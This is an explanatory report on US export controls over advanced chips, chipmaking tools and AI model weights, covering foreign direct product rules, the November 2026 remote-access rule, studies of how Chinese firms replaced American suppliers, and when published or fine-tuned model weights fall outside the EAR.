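In May 2019 the United States put Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, on the Entity List. This restricted American suppliers, but foreign factories could still make Huawei's chips, because those chips were not subject to the EAR. In May 2020 BIS wrote a direct product rule for Huawei and its affiliates that covered chips they designed. In August it extended the rule to chips designed by others. The current version applies if a company with a "footnote 1" mark on the Entity List is a buyer, consignee or end user, or if the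 item will go into anything the company makes, buys or orders. It also covers unfinished wafers, the discs of silicon on which factories make chips.

A rule about one company can be avoided by having another company place the order. In October 2022 BIS turned to types of product and use, writing one direct product rule for advanced computing chips bound for China and another for items that would go into Chinese supercomputers. It also wrote a third for further companies on the Entity List.

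*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the 2022 controls and began to define advanced chips by their total processing performance, a measure explained below. According to the model certificate that BIS published with the changes, the rule on advanced chips had been widened to cover Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from certain allies, as well as companies headquartered in those countries, wherever they took delivery. A Chinese company could therefore no longer avoid the rule by having chips sent to a subsidiary in Europe.

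The December 2024 rules targeted an earlier stage of production, the machines that make chips. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) places them at the start of a series of rules that ran from the last weeks of the Biden administration into the second Trump administration. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) created one direct product rule for chipmaking tools going to Macau or Group D:5, and another for tools going to certain listed companies and advanced factories there.

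These two rules are much harder to design around because they can also cover a foreign tool that contains any chip from a factory using the specified US technology. A South Korean tool maker that replaced its American chips with Taiwanese ones would avoid the zero threshold, which concerns US-origin chips. The direct product rule would still cover its tools, because the Taiwanese factory uses American machines. To avoid that rule too, the tool maker would need chips from a factory that doesn't use American machines.

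The same set of rules added controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's abstract. Makers stack this memory in layers and place it next to an AI processor so that data can reach the processor quickly. It is now in the same control-list category as advanced AI chips, so the advanced-computing direct product rule covers it. That matters because South Korean companies make most of this memory.

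In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the advanced-computing rule to all destinations, which made nearly all advanced AI chips made with the specified US technology subject to the EAR. A Taiwanese-made AI chip shipped to a German company in Germany would ordinarily still need no licence.

By August 2026, Part 734 contained thirteen direct product rules, including rules for Russia and Iran and one for AI model weights, a category that BIS has since abolished.

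### The rule on remote access, November 2026

None of these rules stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

BIS's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts the chips themselves according to who will use them remotely, without declaring cloud computing an export. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Group D:5 or Macau. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't rely on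 not having asked.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). TPP measures how fast a chip can do the arithmetic that AI models depend on, which mostly consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (number of bits in each number)

The formula includes a 2 because each operation combines a multiplication and an addition. TPP is based on the chip's theoretical peak performance, added up across all its processing units, in the number format that gives the highest result. An Nvidia H200, a widely sold AI chip, can do about 495 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. This is consistent with a January BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026), which gives the H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP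 below 21,000.

The threshold of 12,000,000 therefore corresponds to about 760 H200s. That is small compared with the largest AI data centres, which have tens of thousands of chips or more, but far more than most businesses would rent to run an existing model.

The sum covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one unit. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese and other D:5 customers from the rest. Like the 25 percent limit, the threshold encourages this kind of planning. A Chinese company that rented 500 chips from each of several unconnected operators would seem to stay below the threshold, though BIS could treat the arrangement as indirect access if the operators were working together.

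The control continues to apply after the sale. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts to serve D:5 companies above the threshold, the owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case. The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or posts to show users of shopping and social media sites.

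Suppose a Taiwanese company builds a server in which US-origin AI chips make up a fifth of the value. That is below the 25 percent de minimis threshold, but the company can't rely on the threshold if anyone in the supply chain knows that the server is going to a data centre with a prohibited use. Morrison Foerster calls this effectively a "see-through" provision. The same principle drove satellite makers away from American parts, and it now applies to AI chips, although only for one kind of use.

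The rule also requires a licence for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable there. The Commerce Secretary can add countries. Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. BIS formally rescinded most of the Biden administration's January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide scope of the advanced-computing direct product rule. A chip made in Taiwan and sold to a Brazilian company therefore needs an American licence even if it has never been in the United States.

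### What each type of rule demands

| | What a designer must remove | What a seller must be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage threshold | Enough controlled US parts to reach 25 or 10 percent | The classification and price of the US parts, the price of the product, and its destination |
| See-through rule | Every controlled US part | That no part at any level of the product is on the list |
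| Direct product rule | Specified US technology and software from the design, and from the factory's essential equipment | How the product came to be made, and often who will use it and who owns them |

The three tasks differ more in practice than the table suggests. A product team can reach a percentage threshold by choosing different suppliers for the next model. Removing every listed part takes longer and can reduce quality, as satellite makers found. But a chip designer can't remove American machines from someone else's factory. It would have to find a factory whose tools don't depend on the specified US technology, or persuade someone to build one if none exists. The direct product rule is therefore the hardest to escape for as long as chipmaking depends on that technology. It also gives Chinese companies and the Chinese government a reason to replace American factory equipment, whereas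 a percentage threshold encourages companies to replace American parts.

The proof is also difficult in different ways. A maker's own records mostly contain the prices and classifications, although the satellite case shows that a supplier's classification can be wrong for years. They usually don't contain the production history, and a company that buys chips through a distributor may have no idea which machines the factory used. BIS offers a voluntary model certificate in which a supplier declares that its goods would fall under a direct product rule for certain destinations or customers, but a buyer that has one still has to make its own checks.

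For the most advanced chips, BIS has shifted more of the burden of proof onto manufacturers. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra procedures for foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and for the firms that package the chips. When such a company wants to ship certain advanced logic chips, the rules presume that they are AI chips for data centres, whatever the customer has said. The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to rebut the presumption when the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country to which exports of AI chips need a licence. A Taiwanese foundry must then establish what its customer's chip can do before US law treats it as an ordinary chip.

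Allied governments have the least reason to object to the percentage threshold. A product that is at least three-quarters foreign in value is mainly their concern, and under this rule their own export laws usually determine where it can go. Under the see-through rule, one listed part is enough to take that decision away from them. A direct product rule can do the same even if the product contains no American parts. Under Part 734, complying with foreign law doesn't excuse a company from complying with US law, so a South Korean company may need Washington's permission to sell its own product even if Seoul allows the sale.

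BIS has made some concessions to allies. For certain lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers, the zero threshold does not apply if the country that first exported the machine also controls its export. Japan added such equipment to its control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024. The December 2024 rules on chipmaking tools also made exceptions for tools from Japan, the Netherlands and several other allies. An ally can keep its exporters out of US jurisdiction this way, but only by adopting much the same restriction.

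Foreign sellers can also get worse treatment than American ones. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS reviews applications to export H200-class chips from the United States to China case by case if the exporter meets conditions on supply, security and testing. It still applies a presumption of denial to applications to reexport the same chips to China from other countries.

The November 2026 rule has no equivalent of the lithography exception. Brazil and Thailand, both major non-NATO allies of the US, are among the five countries that now need licences. BIS also wrote that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and listed consequences including import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips and a lower status in the US export control system.

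## How chip makers and buyers responded to the controls

The chip controls gave three groups of companies a reason to respond. American toolmakers could build their machines abroad instead of exporting them from the United States. Toolmakers in other countries could remove American parts from their machines. Chinese chip companies could replace their American suppliers. Researchers have measured how much American toolmakers moved production abroad and how much Chinese companies changed suppliers, but they know little about how many American parts foreign toolmakers have removed.

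### American tools made abroad

On an earnings call in 2020, an analyst asked Rick Wallace, the head of the Californian toolmaker KLA, whether a new Commerce Department rule would affect its shipments to China. Wallace said that, as KLA understood the rule, it would affect the tools that came out of California. KLA also had factories in Israel and Singapore.

Gregory Allen measured how common such shipments became in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a late 2024 CSIS paper. He compared Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA's sales of chipmaking tools in China with the value of all US exports of such tools to China. In 2016 the companies' sales were 1.1 times US exports, so nearly everything shipped from the United States. The ratio rose to 1.5 in 2020 and 3.1 in 2024, when at least two-thirds of the sales must have come from plants elsewhere.

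Industry sources told Allen that much of the shift began as a lawful way to avoid controls that covered only exports from US soil. The controls may not explain the whole shift, because the ratio was already rising before the strictest rules and companies may also choose Malaysia or Singapore to cut costs. The United States lost factory work, but its companies kept the sales. The direct product rules have since ended this option for the tools they cover.

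### Foreign toolmakers and their American parts

William Reinsch had thought American satellite makers' market share was "permanently lost". But in CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* (2024), he wrote that it remained "more of a mystery" whether the October 2022 chip controls had led other countries to design out US technology.

ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, argued that its systems contained so little US technology that it could keep shipping all but its most advanced machines to China, according to the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. The newsletter objected that an American subsidiary in San Diego engineers ASML's light sources. A maker with as little US technology as ASML claimed could pass the percentage test without redesigning its machines. The zero threshold of December 2024 is stricter, but its exceptions leave the biggest Japanese and Dutch makers with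 less reason to change their parts.

Tom's Hardware reported that a bipartisan group of US lawmakers wanted the administration to press allies for stricter controls and, if that failed, to consider barring American components from "chokepoint" tools bound for China. Under such a ban, foreign toolmakers would have to choose between using American parts and selling these tools to China, much as satellite builders did.

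Industry sources also told Allen that Chinese customers were requiring American and other foreign toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and to remove US citizens from their supply chains. A Japanese executive spoke of building duplicate supply chains, one for each bloc. These remarks are mostly anonymous and don't show how many companies complied.

### Chinese companies and their suppliers

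In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a New York Fed staff report revised in 2025, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after BIS put Chinese organisations on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. They identified 732 such organisations and matched 92 of them to a commercial database of supplier relationships compiled from company filings, press releases and news. These 92 had 358 affected suppliers.

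The economists compared listed Chinese companies with unlisted ones that also bought from American suppliers, from three years before listing to three years after. Because BIS listed companies in different years, the economists made a separate comparison for each round of listings and pooled the results, a method called stacked difference-in-differences. They used the same method for the American suppliers and for suppliers in other countries. A coefficient β in their regressions converts to a percentage change of e^β − 1, so a coefficient of 0.470 for new Chinese suppliers means 60 percent more of them.

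| After a Chinese company is listed | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Its ended relationships with US suppliers | +70 to 76% |
| Its new relationships with Chinese suppliers | +49 to 60% |
| Its total number of suppliers | No clear change |
| Chinese share of its suppliers | +34 to 35% |
| US share of its suppliers | −25 to −28% |
| New Chinese customers of its American suppliers | −38 to −41% |
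| Total revenue of its suppliers in US-allied countries | +14 to 17% |

The Chinese companies seem to have replaced their American suppliers with Chinese ones, since their total number of suppliers barely changed. But the database counts relationships, so it doesn't show how much spending shifted or whether the new parts were as good. It also relies on public disclosure, and listed companies have reason not to disclose any American suppliers they still have, which would make the shift look more complete than it was. The listed companies also include many outside the chip industry.

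Suppliers in allied countries also seem to have gained revenue, though the estimate covers sales to all customers, and their profits did not clearly rise. The gain shrank to 3 to 5 percent when the economists included suppliers from every country except the United States.

American suppliers dropped not only the listed Chinese companies but also some that were not on any list, probably because they feared future listings or illegal resale. (The report's text puts the fall in new Chinese customers at 60 to 68 percent, but its coefficients imply the 38 to 41 percent in the table.) The suppliers did not make up the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries within three years. Their share prices fell 2.5 percent more than the market would predict, a loss of $857 million for the average company. Revenue fell about 8 percent and employment about 7 percent, relative to similar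 firms. Capital spending did not fall, which is some evidence against critics' frequent argument that lost Chinese revenue holds back American innovation, although the economists did not measure research spending.

The data end in 2023. More recent figures for chipmaking tools show Chinese makers gaining quickly in their home market, though analysts measure their share differently. Caixin Global (2025), summarising a US congressional committee's report, put the share at 21 percent in the second quarter of 2025. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) is based on installed tools instead. Lee (2026), in a Korean-language article for ETNews, reported both kinds of figure from the Chinese analysis firm Jiwei.

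| Period | Chinese-made share of chipmaking tools in China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.6% of purchases by value (another estimate is 15%) | Allen |
| 2024 | About 25% of installed tools | Wang |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 21% of the market | Caixin Global |
| 2025 | About 23% of spending on new tools | Lee |
| 2025 | About 35% of installed tools | Wang, Lee |

Chinese companies kept buying large quantities of foreign tools during the same years. According to Caixin Global, they spent $38 billion with five leading foreign suppliers in 2024, and China accounted for 44 percent of Tokyo Electron's revenue and 36 percent of both ASML's and Applied Materials'. Chinese buyers also made up 70 percent of ASML's sales of immersion machines, its most capable type below the top "EUV" line, according to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). In 2025, China's share of revenue was still more than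 40 percent at Tokyo Electron and 29.1 percent at ASML, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*.

Chinese buyers responded partly by stockpiling chipmaking tools. Allen found that the three big American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, and thinks the most likely reason is that buyers were rushing to get tools before the next round of controls. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought.

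### Beijing and the H200

A buyer's own government can also force substitution. After BIS opened the way for Nvidia's H200 chips in January 2026, Chinese companies still needed Beijing's permission to buy them. In July, Chinese officials told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number if they said how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might stay below 200,000, which *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) put at less than half of what the companies had requested.

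The United States approved far more sales of Nvidia H200 chips to China than were delivered. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that Washington was licensing more buyers in July while shipments remained negligible. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, a tenth of what the United States had cleared them to buy, according to a Financial Times report cited in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland to help Chinese chipmakers grow.

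The companies wanted the American chip and Washington was willing to license it, so the US control was not what kept most of the H200s out. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. A critic of the controls could reply that earlier American bans taught Beijing not to depend on Nvidia. That may well be true, but it would mean that relaxing a control doesn't undo its effect, which weakens the case for relaxing it to win back customers.

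James (2026) wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese-made chips had by then cornered the market. Chinese companies might have bought far fewer of them if Beijing had not rationed the American alternative, so the chips' market share is weak evidence of their quality. Keeping H200s abroad may also have become harder, because tens of thousands of them far exceed the threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access.

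### Did the controls build a rival industry?

Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, argue that unilateral controls have "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to do without American tools, benefiting Chinese and third-country makers. Two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded their report. Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* reports that some people in the Chinese industry also think US-led restrictions hastened its growth.

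Allen replies that China wanted this industry anyway. The modern series of American controls began in April 2018, with a ban on sales to the telecommunications company ZTE. A 2006 Chinese government plan had already called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. A 2015 roadmap set targets for Chinese-made tools, including half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips before 2020 and domestic production of EUV machines before 2030. The state's "Big Fund" invested in the toolmaker AMEC the same year.

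These dates show that the controls did not create the ambition, but they might still have made Chinese companies pursue it faster. Allen accepts that they increased the desire for Chinese tools. After the ZTE ban, Beijing told local governments to "do everything in their power" for the chip sector. In 2019 Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes storage chips, began a campaign to remove American technology, with more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers working on it. YMTC acted because it feared US controls, although no significant one applied to it at the time, and a narrower rule might not have reassured it.

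Crosignani and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on timing. Before the Chinese companies in their study were listed, they were not adding Chinese suppliers faster than comparable companies were. The difference appeared only after listing, so long-standing national policy is not enough to explain it. However, Beijing may have given listed companies extra help at the same time.

The timing is harder to interpret for the toolmaking industry as a whole. Allen found that research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast from 2015 onwards, and somewhat more slowly after 2021. Allen suggests that the early controls motivated Chinese firms without cutting off foreign help, while those of 2022 and 2023 cut off much of it. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has risen sharply since then, which fits this explanation less well. But stockpiling had inflated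 foreign sales in 2023 and 2024, so the Chinese share would probably have risen when the stockpiling ended, even without new controls. Lee also mentions a worldwide shortage of chipmaking tools, which sent more buyers to Chinese suppliers.

China came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them without any US controls on that equipment, so a Chinese industry can grow without controls. In chipmaking tools, *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) reports that Chinese firms' share of the world market in 2025 was 12.6 percent for polishing tools, 10.2 percent for etching and cleaning, 9.8 percent for deposition (laying down thin films) and 0.2 percent for lithography. Their largest gains that year were in ion implanters and deposition, where American companies have been strong. This is what one would expect if Chinese buyers were avoiding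 American suppliers in particular.

Lithography fits Allen's view better. China had lost access to EUV machines by 2019 and, despite years of strong motivation, has not produced a competitive replacement. McGuire (2025) told a House committee that the controls had slowed China's advanced chipmaking, but that gaps in Dutch and Japanese rules had moved market share away from American firms. Lithography is still not a clean test, because Washington tends to control the technologies that are hardest to copy, and Chinese factories could still buy ASML's immersion machines.

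The controls probably sped up the switch to Chinese products where Chinese firms could already make usable ones, and slowed China down where they couldn't. It is unclear how much they sped up the switch, because state-owned firms accounted for 69 percent of the leading toolmakers' 2024 revenue from China, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, and Beijing could have steered much of that spending towards Chinese tools even without the controls.

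### Substitutes, time, cost and the reach of the rules

Replacing foreign tools can take years. Seven years after YMTC began its campaign to do so, it was aiming for 70 percent domestic tools, and its advanced chips still depended on foreign ones, according to *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026). Companies that can't wait for a substitute sometimes find a way to do without one, which Reinsch calls "designing around". In 2022 Chinese firms were already stacking and bonding chips together to get more performance from less advanced manufacturing. They have also upgraded immersion machines to make chips that once required EUV, according to AEI.

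Substitution has also been expensive for Chinese suppliers. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) found that nine of ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue in the first half of 2026, by between 13.9 and 49.1 percent, but that their gross margins mostly did not rise. Dozens of firms make similar products, and Yicai Global's sources expect mergers. State support can sustain such an industry for a long time, while a private foreign toolmaker would have to recover the cost of a redesign from its customers.

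How companies could avoid the controls depended on what the controls covered. Moving a factory abroad worked while a control covered only exports from US soil, and replacing US parts worked while it covered only US content. Neither is enough against a direct product rule. Chinese toolmakers can offer a way out, but they need components too, and according to Allen, they have been unable to legally buy American subcomponents or expertise since October 2022. They had record orders stretching into 2027, but component delays could hold up deliveries, according to Li (2026) in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*.

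## When an AI model falls outside US export control

An AI model's weights stop being subject to the EAR once anyone can download them, even if an American company trained the model on American chips in Texas. The exclusion that allows this is much older than today's AI models and covers published information and software of almost every kind. A developer can therefore avoid US export controls by posting the weights online, while a chip designer has to find a factory that doesn't use American machines.

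### What counts as publishing

Under Part 734, the EAR normally cover everything in the United States and everything of US origin. They exclude published information and software, the results of fundamental research, university teaching and the contents of patents. Excluded items need no licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security for any destination, the Entity List doesn't restrict them, and they don't count as US content inside a foreign product.

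eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines unclassified technology or software as published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Its examples include subscriptions that anyone may buy, public libraries, open conferences and websites that the public can visit. Putting weights on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, easily fits the last example.

Charging for a model probably doesn't stop it from counting as published, since the subscription example allows charging. Showing weights only to approved researchers, or to customers who promise to keep them secret, is not publication. A licence that forbids users to pass on copies would be a restriction on further dissemination. A licence like Moonshot's, which makes large hosting companies negotiate terms, is arguable because it limits who may sell access to the model but leaves most people free to share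 the file.

The definition protects people who send an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm to journal reviewers, or to researchers doing fundamental research, intending to make it public. It doesn't clearly protect an American developer that sends unreleased weights to a hosting company in Paris a week before launch.

Offering a chatbot to everyone does not seem to make its model's weights available to the public, because users receive only its answers. Harvard Law Review nevertheless calls the exclusion a "plausible out" for Anthropic, which received the June 2026 order on foreign access to two hosted models.

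Publishing a model's weights is the quickest lawful way to take it outside the EAR. Satellite builders spent years replacing parts and collecting certificates from suppliers, and one of them still got it wrong. A developer that publishes weights needs no certificates or calculations, even though the model is still American. But the developer gives competitors what a closed developer sells, and it can't take the weights back. Its unreleased models and private training code remain under the EAR, and Treasury sanctions can still bar it from doing business with particular people.

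### Free speech and the limits of the exclusion

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to control speech and the press. According to Harvard Law Review, the exclusion for published material reflects "First Amendment values of free access to information". Requiring a licence to publish technical material would let the government decide in advance what people could say. American lawyers call this a prior restraint, and courts rarely allow it.

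In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the licensing rules for publishing encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, but the government then loosened its rules, and the court never decided the question again. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

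Neither case involved model weights, and there are arguments for and against treating weights like source code. Researchers publish weights, as they do source code, so that others can check and build on their work. But programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights are billions of numbers that nobody wrote and hardly anyone can read. Most people want weights in order to run the model.

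BIS already refuses the exclusion to some files for much the same reason. Files that a computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun stay under the EAR even when anyone can download them, according to the eCFR. Published encryption software also stays under the EAR unless it meets extra conditions. Encryption source code is subject to the EAR in electronic form but not in a printed book.

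BIS could try to write a similar exception for AI weights, and it could act quickly because its rules are exempt from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take comments first. Congress has also restricted BIS less than the Treasury. The statute behind most US sanctions contains the Berman Amendment, which bars controls on "informational materials", while the EAR have no such limit, according to the law review. The exclusion for open weights therefore depends on a regulation that BIS can amend and on a constitutional question that the courts haven't settled. But an amendment would do little about weights that people had already downloaded.

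### The one attempt to list model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to the Commerce Department's control list for the first time. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created entry 4E091, which covered the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as one addition or one multiplication.

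The count included the main training run and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not the work of collecting and preparing data. BIS gave an example for a very simple model with N weights:

1. The model processes one piece of training data, which takes about 2N operations.
2. The computer works backwards through the model to see how each weight should change, which takes about 4N more.
3. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations.

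By the same arithmetic, a model with 500 billion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. That training would take a little over three months on 30,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed.

BIS chose computing power as a stand-in for capability and accepted that better measures might appear. It set the threshold where it did because models below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them "would be ineffective". It controlled the weights rather than the model's answers because someone who holds the weights can more easily remove the developer's safeguards and can copy the model without limit.

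The entry required a licence for every destination, but companies with headquarters in the United States or in 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could usually receive weights under an exception. They had to store the weights securely and outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. BIS would refuse everyone else a licence by default. Customers anywhere could still use a controlled model over the internet, because the rule added no restriction on such access.

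#### Open models and fine-tunes

The entry did not cover published weights, regardless of the computing power used to train them. BIS said it knew of no open model above the threshold at the time, and that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". Open weights let small research groups study safety, small companies build products such as translation tools, and governments examine the models for themselves. The exemption did not depend on any of these judgements, because it followed from the general exclusion for published technology.

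Open models also affected which closed models needed a licence. A closed model was exempt if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model. If matching that model would take 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed American model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt, although it was over the basic threshold. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal weights weaker than those they could download. The limit for exemption could rise as open models improved, but better training methods would not lower it. A strong open release from a Chinese company could therefore have exempted an American company's closed model.

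People often adapt open models. BIS relied on a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, which observed that customising a model usually takes much less knowledge and computing power than creating one. The entry therefore exempted models derived from published weights, even if the new version was private. The exemption ended if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer could add up to 7.5 × 10^25. The rule's explanatory introduction gave the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25, but the entry itself and the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *The Parting Blow*, gave it as 2.5 × 10^25.

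#### Models trained abroad on US chips

A list entry alone would not have covered a model trained in Sweden by a Swedish company, because the weights would not be of US origin. BIS closed that gap with a new foreign direct product rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The rule treated the data centre as a factory and the weights as its product. Foreign weights came under the EAR if they met the description in 4E091 and came from a data centre whose essential equipment included advanced chips subject to the EAR.

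A Swedish model could be subject to the EAR even if Swedish engineers wrote all its code. If a factory in Taiwan uses American machines to make an AI chip, the chip is subject to the EAR, and so are the weights the Swedish company trains on it. Later fine-tuning on other chips wouldn't have removed the weights from US jurisdiction.

The same company could avoid all of this by publishing its weights. BIS added an exemption for "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code" to the conditions for trusted data centres. A developer in Brazil that used US chips would have needed US permission, which BIS would normally refuse, to sell its closed weights to a company in Argentina, but it could have published them to the whole world without permission. The rule thus gave developers outside the favoured countries a reason to publish their weights, which no government can easily recall once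 they are public.

Nobody can say whether developers would have responded that way, because BIS never enforced the rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Entry 4E091 stayed on the list, unenforced, until BIS removed it on 19 November 2026 in its rule on remote access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster. The direct product rule for weights covered only items described in 4E091, so it has covered nothing since then.

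Closed weights in the United States remain subject to the EAR but have no entry of their own on the control list, so they presumably fall into EAR99, the class for unlisted items. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most countries without a licence, though not to embargoed countries or to many organisations on the Entity List. BIS can also require a licence for a particular transaction by writing to the company.

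### Why a model has no percentage of US content

Under the 2025 rule, whether a model was controlled depended on how much computing power went into it and which chips supplied that power, not on what share of the model was American. The ordinary de minimis test would still apply if a foreign developer mixed controlled US technology into its own, but that test is hard to apply to a model.

An engineer can identify, price and replace the American parts in a satellite, but a file of weights has no separate parts like these. Training data affects all the weights together, and nobody can remove the American contribution and leave the rest. The test for technology compares the value of the controlled US technology with the total value of the foreign technology that includes it, so someone would have to decide what to count.

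Computing power is the largest cost, but the chips stay in the data centre, and the percentage test ignores the tools used to make a product. Training data is in some sense inside the model, but much of it comes from public websites and books, which the EAR excludes as published material. Similarly, developers everywhere use American software tools, but many of those tools are open source, and most of the code isn't part of the weights.

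The weights themselves still matter when a foreign company starts from an American model. Suppose an Italian company pays an American developer $10 million for a copy of its closed weights, trains them further on medical texts and sells the result for $40 million. The American developer used 10^26 operations to train the original model, and the Italian company added 10^25.

| What is counted | American share |
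|---|---|
| Price | 25% |
| Training operations | 91% |
| Weights that still have their original value | Close to 0% |
| Weights that began with an American value | 100% |

The EAR use fair market value, so price is probably the right measure. At 25 percent, the Italian model would fall just outside US jurisdiction for most destinations. But developers of the most capable closed models rarely sell copies of their weights, so there may be no market price. An open model is free and doesn't count toward the percentage anyway.

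For now the difficulty is mostly theoretical. US content counts only if it would need a licence for the destination, and since 4E091 was removed, American weights alone need no licence for most countries. The Italian company's countable US share would be zero for Kenya, whichever row of the table it used. If BIS listed weights again, it would have to choose a measure or, as in 2025, avoid the question by looking at the chips instead.

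### Five models under the 2025 rule and today

The table applies the 2025 rule as BIS wrote it and then the rules that remain. It assumes that models are closed unless described as open, and that each closed model is more capable than any open model. Every model except the distilled one took more than 10^26 operations to train.

| Model | Under the 2025 rule | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in France on US chips | Subject to the EAR, with a licence needed for many foreign buyers | Ordinarily outside the EAR |
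| Made in India by fine-tuning US open weights | Exempt if the extra training was below the limit | Outside the EAR |
| Chinese open model on a US cloud | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |
| Distilled in Singapore from a US closed model | Subject to the EAR if trained on chips that were | Ordinarily outside the EAR |
| Trained abroad on chips made without US technology | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |

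France was one of the 18 favoured places, so the French developer could have sent its weights to a German bank, or to that bank's Nairobi office, under the exception for allies. It would have needed a licence to send them to a Kenyan bank, but not to run the model in France and serve that bank over the internet. Now that 4E091 is gone, no direct product rule is aimed at model weights, so the developer can ordinarily sell copies without a US licence. Some direct product rules for particular customers, such as Huawei, are broad enough that a careful exporter would still check them. The chips remain subject to the EAR, including the November 2026 rule on remote access.

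The Indian company could have kept its fine-tuned version private and still exported it freely if it stayed within the limit on extra training. Beyond that limit, it would have had to consider the total number of training operations, including those used for the original American model, and the chips it had used. India was not on the list of favoured countries, so the company's own customers would mostly have faced a presumption of refusal. Today the amount of extra training makes no difference. An American company that did the same work in California would be worse off, because its private version would be an unpublished item in the United States and so subject to the EAR, though probably as EAR99.

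US export controls do not cover the Chinese open model even while it sits on a server in Virginia, because published material is excluded even when it is in the United States. The cloud company can serve the model to customers abroad without a BIS licence for the weights. To stop the company from hosting the model, the US government would need some other power, such as the one in a presidential order on foreign technology in American networks, which according to Harvard Law Review was designed to target imports.

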